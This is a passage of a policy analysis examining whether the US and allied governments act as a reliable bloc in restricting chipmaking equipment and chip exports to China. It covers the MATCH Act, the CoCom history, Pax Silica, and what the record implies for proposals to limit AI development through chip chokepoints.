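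Still, 2026 was a poor test of the threat. An ally that expected to defeat the bill had no reason to concede in advance, and conceding would have helped the sponsors argue that pressure works. Allies' response after the bill became law would be a better test. If Trump signed the defence bill on 20 December, they would have until 19 May 2027 under a 150-day deadline, or until 17 August under the House substitute's 240-day deadline.

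That is a tight schedule by past standards. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to act in January 2023, but Japan took 177 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took 217. The Dutch government's September 2024 order on older immersion machines, however, took effect five days after the minister issued it. If the Netherlands missed the deadline, it would probably be because the government did not want to comply.

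### Whether forced agreement is coalition behaviour

If the Netherlands banned repairs at SMIC in May 2027 to prevent BIS from imposing its own ban, Dutch and American rules would match in scope and timing, which is alignment as defined here. It would also be coalition behaviour only if the Dutch government would keep the ban after the threat disappeared. The bill requires BIS to restore its own controls if an ally relaxes its rules, which suggests that its sponsors doubt the Dutch would.

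There is still a reasonable case for counting compelled alignment as alignment. Governments in ordinary alliances also bargain and make threats, and American pressure played a part in the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 to 2025 too. The motive behind a ban makes no difference to a Chinese fab that cannot get a lens replaced. A government may also come to believe in a policy it first adopted under pressure, as the Dutch government may have done with its controls on immersion machines.

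But pressure gets Washington only the cooperation it can specify and check. A law can bar ASML from sending a spare part, but it is much harder to make a reluctant government look for front companies, warn Washington about a suspicious order or propose a restriction that BIS has not thought of.

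## Whether the coalition acts as one bloc: the argument premise by premise

Policies that rely on allied chip companies usually assume that the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can together decide what China may buy. The five companies have mostly obeyed the rules that applied to them. It is less clear whether, without a threat like the MATCH Act, their governments would restrict the next product as broadly and quickly as Washington wanted.

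### Five tests

A bloc here is a group of governments that all stop their companies from supplying the same things to the same buyers. It is reliable if it passes five tests.

- **Scope.** Members restrict the same goods, services and buyers.
- **Time.** They act before buyers can stock up. Six months is a reasonable limit, slightly longer than the 150 days in the MATCH Act.
- **Exceptions.** Exemptions, licences and illegal sales are too small to restore much of what the controls deny.
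- **Cost.** Members give up business they could have kept.
- **Consent.** Washington does not have to threaten members, or bind their companies directly, each time it wants a new restriction.

Only scope, time and exceptions matter to a Chinese fab waiting for a machine. Cost and consent help predict what coalition members will do next, because a government that has given up little, or has acted only under pressure, may behave differently once it has to give up more or the pressure stops.

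### The argument and the record

The case for treating the group as reliable rests on five premises.

1. Few suppliers hold each chokepoint.
2. Some government can bind each supplier.
3. Suppliers follow new restrictions in time.
4. Exceptions and leakage stay small.
5. The arrangement survives changes of interest and government.

If all five premises are true, Washington can count on the group to deny China a particular technology. The argument depends on every premise, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding in a new dispute, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

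| Episode | Scope | Time | Exceptions | Cost | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine, 2019 | Full | Before delivery | None confirmed | Small | After US pressure |
| Huawei, 2020 | Full | Four months | Few, until the Sophgo chips | Large, but soon replaced | No, US law applied |
| Immersion DUV machines, 2023–24 | Partial, later close | About 11 months | Older models, late shipments, repairs | Small, as Chinese sales rose | Mixed |
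| Korean fabs in China, since 2022 | No matching Korean rules | – | Whole plants | Limits on growth | No, US licences |
| HBM, 2024 | Nearly full | Four weeks, after months of warning | Large stockpiles | Large for Samsung | No, US law applied |
| Foundry orders, 2026 | Full | Three days | Not yet known | Chinese orders lost or delayed | No, US law applied |
| MATCH Act, 2026 | Not yet matched | Deadline not yet running | Softer rule on repairs | Possibly 10% of ASML's 2028 revenue | No, by design |

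No episode passes all five tests. The EUV case comes closest, but it involved one machine that ASML had not yet delivered. Because American law bound the companies directly, the restrictions on chips did well on the scope and time tests but are not evidence that the South Korean or Taiwanese government would have acted alone.

### Few suppliers, under different governments

The premise that suppliers are few holds for lithography, HBM and the most advanced foundry work, but not for etching or deposition.

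*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how this kind of concentration gives governments power. The paper describes the world economy as networks in which business gathers around a few hubs, because the largest hubs are efficient, learn faster and attract still more users. A government with authority over a hub can cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and can collect information on what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). One of the paper's two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

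Farrell and Newman argue that a government needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and domestic institutions that can use it. If the hubs are in several countries, the governments may have to coordinate. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, and Farrell and Newman expect that the United States and its allies can use both effects there only while they agree.

The chip controls fit this theory well. Washington had authority over TSMC's chips and could cut off Huawei without Taiwan's help, but it had no authority over ASML's EUV machine and had to persuade the Dutch government. The controls also produce information. Foundries now send BIS quarterly reports on some of their customers, and ASML's engineers can see which machines a Chinese fab is running.

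Cutting a fab off from ASML has a less immediate effect than cutting a bank off from SWIFT, because the fab keeps the machines it has already bought. With chip tools, denying access can also conflict with gathering information, because a ban on repairs would strengthen the chokepoint but deprive Washington of what allied engineers see when they service the machines.

The premise that each supplier has a government that can bind it is true, but it doesn't follow that one government can bind all five. Even if BIS claimed jurisdiction over Dutch and Japanese machines, it would still need those countries' governments to restrict their own engineers.

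### What changes when one supplier stays out

A hypothetical example shows why some members matter more than others. Suppose Chinese fabs want 100 lithography machines and 100 etching machines. Without controls, a Dutch company would supply 95 of the lithography machines and a Japanese company the other 5. American companies would supply 50 of the etching machines, a Japanese company 25 and Chinese companies 25. Tokyo Electron's real share of the world market in dry etching is close to the 25% assumed here for the Japanese company.

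The supply that the controls deny is then:

denied supply = 100 − (outsiders' normal sales × their growth)

The result can't fall below zero. "Outsiders" are the suppliers that do not join the controls, always including the Chinese ones. Their growth is 1 if they sell the same amount as before and 2 if they sell twice as much.

| Stage | Foreign supplier that stays out | Machines denied at first | Machines denied once outsiders double their sales |
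|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None | 100 | 100 |
| Lithography | Japanese company | 95 | 90 |
| Lithography | Dutch company | 5 | 0 |
| Etching | None | 75 | 50 |
| Etching | Japanese company | 50 | 0 |

In lithography, the controls would work almost as well without the small supplier but would be useless without the large one. In etching, the Japanese company has only a quarter of the market, but without it the share of machines denied would eventually fall from half to none, because Chinese suppliers are already outside the coalition and growing. Doubling sales would take time, since toolmakers have to expand their factories and fabs have to test unfamiliar machines, but it is plausible given how quickly ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese customers grew after 2022.

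A fab needs both lithography and etching machines, so the scarcer type limits how many production lines it can complete. If Chinese fabs get only 10 of the 100 lithography machines they want, they can equip about a tenth of the planned lines, even if they get all 100 etching machines. Complete control of lithography could therefore make up for weak control of etching. In that case, Tokyo Electron's sales would hurt Lam Research and Applied Materials more than they helped China.

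However, the calculation covers only new machines, and Chinese fabs already have several hundred immersion machines. A fab with spare lithography capacity can increase its output of advanced chips by adding etching and deposition machines, which multipatterning uses heavily. For the next few years, etching and deposition, over which the group has less control, may be what limits Chinese output.

### Speed and exceptions

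How quickly companies follow US controls depends mainly on which country's law applies. BIS stopped the chipmakers within days or months, while the Dutch and Japanese governments took most of a year to match the first American controls on machines. The Dutch government has since become faster, so the premise that suppliers follow in time is becoming more accurate for listed machines, though it still fails for repairs.

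The premise that exceptions stay small is less well supported, partly because Washington itself exempted Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. The exceptions are far too large if the aim of the controls is to stop China from expanding its chip industry, but the record is better if the aim is to keep its advanced production small.

Even the record on EUV is now disputed. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ASML denied an American accusation that one of its most advanced machines had reached China. Nobody has published evidence for the accusation. One machine would add little to China's chip output, but Chinese engineers could learn a great deal by taking it apart.

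Some exceptions exist because strict enforcement would also hurt countries outside China. Gore-Langton compares a halt to ASML's repairs with the Nexperia dispute and warns that such a halt could stall a large part of world chip production. Allies that buy chips from Chinese fabs have reason to want those fabs to keep running, whatever they think of China's military.

### The record of CoCom

Western governments have run an export-control bloc before. The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and it lasted until 1994. Members agreed unanimously on common lists and enforced them under their own laws, without a treaty. By the late 1980s, they included Japan and most of NATO.

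CoCom did better than today's group on scope and exceptions, because its members shared lists and could veto one another's sales of listed goods. It did less well on consent. Under a 1951 law, the US threatened to cut off aid to allies that traded strategic goods with communist countries. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, wrote during the Cold War that Washington had led its allies to agree "by persuasion and pressure". They also wrote that US policymakers often acted outside the consensus, for example by controlling what allied countries did with American parts. The de minimis rule imposes similar controls today.

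The allies disagreed particularly over China. After China entered the Korean War, they restricted trade with it even more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, a policy called the "China Differential", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. Britain dropped the stricter treatment in 1957 because it wanted more trade, and other allies followed. The United States kept its own embargo until the 1970s. CoCom survived the split, but its controls on China were limited to those the allies would accept.

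Its best-known failure involved Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba. Between 1982 and 1984 it sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled milling machines for making propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the control systems. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese government it was exporting a simpler type of machine. American officials believed the sale helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. After the sale became public in 1987, Norwegian police found that a French company, Forest-Liné, had also sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines.

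*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) treats the case as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings. CoCom had only 14 staff in the 1980s and could not punish anyone. It depended on members to check what their exporters told them, much as BIS depended on TSMC to know who was behind Sophgo's order. But Toshiba Machine's managers knew what they were selling, while there is no public evidence that TSMC knew its chips would go to Huawei.

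The aftermath resembles the argument over the MATCH Act. CoCom's members agreed to tougher enforcement in January 1988, partly to dissuade Congress from imposing trade sanctions, according to Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. Congress passed sanctions that summer anyway. An ally that tightens its controls to head off an American law may therefore still face that law.

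But Japan stayed in CoCom despite the sanctions and increased the penalties in its foreign trade law, which METI now uses to control exports of chipmaking equipment. Japan depended on the United States for its defence and shared its fear of the Soviet navy, and it sold the Soviet Union relatively little. By contrast, at the peak in 2023, China bought over 40% of what Tokyo Electron sold.

CoCom also suggests that the consent test may be too strict, because the organisation lasted for more than four decades even though American pressure helped create it. Unlike the chip controls, CoCom had a standing procedure for adding goods and approving exceptions, so Washington did not need a new diplomatic campaign for every machine.

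### Changes of government and interest

Published controls have survived elections well. Dutch trade ministers from three parties have kept or extended the lists of controlled machines, and Japan has added to its own list under three prime ministers. Private promises and exemptions have lasted less well. For example, the Dutch retreated on repairs, and the Korean plants lost their open-ended status.

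Nobody yet knows whether the controls would survive a long fall in demand. So far, limiting sales to China has cost the five companies less than their Chinese sales figures suggest, because other customers have kept buying. But all five now depend on the AI boom. If it ended, Chinese orders would become more valuable to all of them, and they would lobby their governments at the same time.

A member's interests can also change because the leader's do. Since late 2025, the United States has allowed some sales of powerful AI chips to China while asking allies to sell it fewer chipmaking machines. BIS approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that companies had applied to export, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The approved total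 exceeds the highest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output of AI processors, 800,000. However, the approved chips were not necessarily delivered. Nvidia said it later stopped shipping its H200 chips to China, and it is unclear how many had arrived.

The committee released these figures on 19 November 2026, the day BIS's new foundry rule took effect and TSMC had to stop some Chinese orders. Al Bayan points out that the two policies do not conflict legally, because finished chips and foundry services fall under different licensing rules. There is also a strategic case for combining them. Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep Chinese AI companies dependent on American suppliers, whereas lithography machines help China make its own chips.

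That argument is coherent, but the policy it supports divides the costs unevenly. ASML and Tokyo Electron give up sales of machines, while Nvidia sells China the chips that those machines would help China replace. Dutch critics object to this, and CoCom's members had similar complaints. President Carter refused a licence for a Sperry-Univac computer bound for the Soviet Union and later reversed the decision. Allies suspected that Washington had discouraged their sales to help American companies.

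Washington has also bargained with its rules. For example, it suspended the half-ownership rule in its truce with China. Farrell and Newman had argued that control over hubs mostly favours the United States. In a later Foreign Affairs essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, they write that the country is learning what it is like when others use such methods against it.

These reversals give allies a reason to wait. A government that adopts a restriction early loses sales and may anger China, and it gains nothing if Washington then trades the restriction away. Waiting risks American pressure, but Washington may drop the demand in the meantime. The premise that the arrangement survives changes of interest is therefore weakest for new and informal restrictions, especially if Washington might want to bargain with them.

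### Pax Silica

The US State Department tried to give the group a more permanent form in December 2025 by launching Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. The declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and investment. It does not mention China or list any goods that members must restrict. On technology controls, the signatories recognise the importance of "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies", so each government keeps its own policy.

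NE Global lists the Netherlands among the first signatories of the Pax Silica declaration, but according to Gore-Langton, the Dutch government attended the launch and did not sign until 23 June 2026, when it could act with its European partners. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a way to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business. Taiwan attended the June 2026 summit without signing, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院* (2026).

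The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed during a trip he made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. His government hoped that looking like a dependable partner would convince Congress that the existing controls on ASML were enough. Because the signature was partly an attempt to avoid more controls, it is poor evidence that the Netherlands would accept them.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers the initiative the best available way to cooperate on AI supply chains but finds few tangible results so far. He describes it as a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which Washington combines a common declaration with separate bilateral agreements. This lets the United States draw on each partner's strengths without requiring the members to agree with one another on much.

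In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the first signatories included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The Netherlands and Taiwan, the home countries of ASML and TSMC, were not among them.

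Singapore's membership did not exempt it from American rules either. On 16 November, the day Combs's report appeared, BIS released the foundry rule, which made it harder for Singaporean chip designers to order advanced chips. The US had reasons for the rule, but a partner that gets no better treatment for joining has less reason to make sacrifices for the group.

### A coalition of the willing or separate dependencies

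Two models can explain much of this behaviour. The first is a coalition of the willing, in which governments restrict exports because they agree that China's access to advanced chips is dangerous. The second is a set of separate dependencies, in which each government or company gives Washington what it must to keep American tools, customers, subsidies or military protection. Farrell and Newman draw a similar contrast between "power with" and "power over". They associate the former with liberal scholars, who expect networks to encourage cooperation, but argue that networks with a few hubs produce lasting imbalances of power.

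If governments shared Washington's fears, they should have acted fastest on the most dangerous technology. Under the separate-dependencies model, they and their companies should have acted fastest where Washington had the most legal power over them. Chip restrictions have taken effect within days or months and machine restrictions more slowly, which favours the separate-dependencies model. The EUV decision is an exception, because it came early, when American law did not cover the machine, and concerned the technology that worried Washington most.

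If members take part willingly, we would also expect them to go further than Washington asks at times. Japan did so in 2023, when it put export controls on every immersion machine and several kinds of deposition equipment that were missing from the American list. The European Commission found a way around Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers. These measures are hard to explain by obedience alone, though the governments may also have hoped to earn goodwill in Washington.

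Members of a coalition would normally help one another under pressure, but there is little evidence that this one's do. South Korea declined to tell its companies not to take Micron's Chinese customers. The EU reached its own understanding with China on rare earths while Japan was running short of yttrium. The most visible act of solidarity in 2026 was against Washington. Xinhua reported that five other EU governments backed the Netherlands against the MATCH Act.

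Allies' separate dependencies on the United States explain the timing and the exemptions better, while shared concern helps to explain why no ally has tried to lift its main controls. But the dependency explanation is hard to disprove. Nearly every ally relies on the United States for something, so almost any concession can look like the result of dependence. A fairer test would be what allies did if Washington dropped its own controls on immersion machines and stopped asking for theirs. They would keep their controls if they shared its concern, but would soon grant more licences if they had been acting out of dependence. American approvals of Nvidia's chips do not provide this test, because Washington has kept up its pressure on allies over machines.

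Washington has to maintain each dependency separately, and companies can weaken some of them by replacing American parts. China can also try to exploit them one at a time. James Jungbok Lee recounts that after the US government held up SK Hynix's plans for Dalian, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. China would find it harder to undermine a shared view of the danger by appealing to one company's losses.

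### Limits on AI development

Some proposals for limiting AI development would use the same chokepoints, for example by capping the number of advanced chips that any company may buy. The coalition would have to leave fewer gaps and exceptions than it has with China, because one foundry that kept selling could supply many of the buyers that others refused. It would also have to accept much higher costs, because a cap on AI chips would fall on the companies' largest customers and reduce the demand that has made the China controls affordable. Obedience to those controls is therefore weak evidence that the five companies and their governments would support such limits. Some of the legal tools already exist, since the Dutch licence requirement for lithography machines covers every destination outside the EU. American export controls are less useful, because they do not by themselves limit what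 companies build or use inside the United States. The companies would probably obey a law that clearly bound them, as they have since 2019. It would be harder to get their governments to pass such a law and keep it, and Washington would have to restrict some of its own largest companies first.
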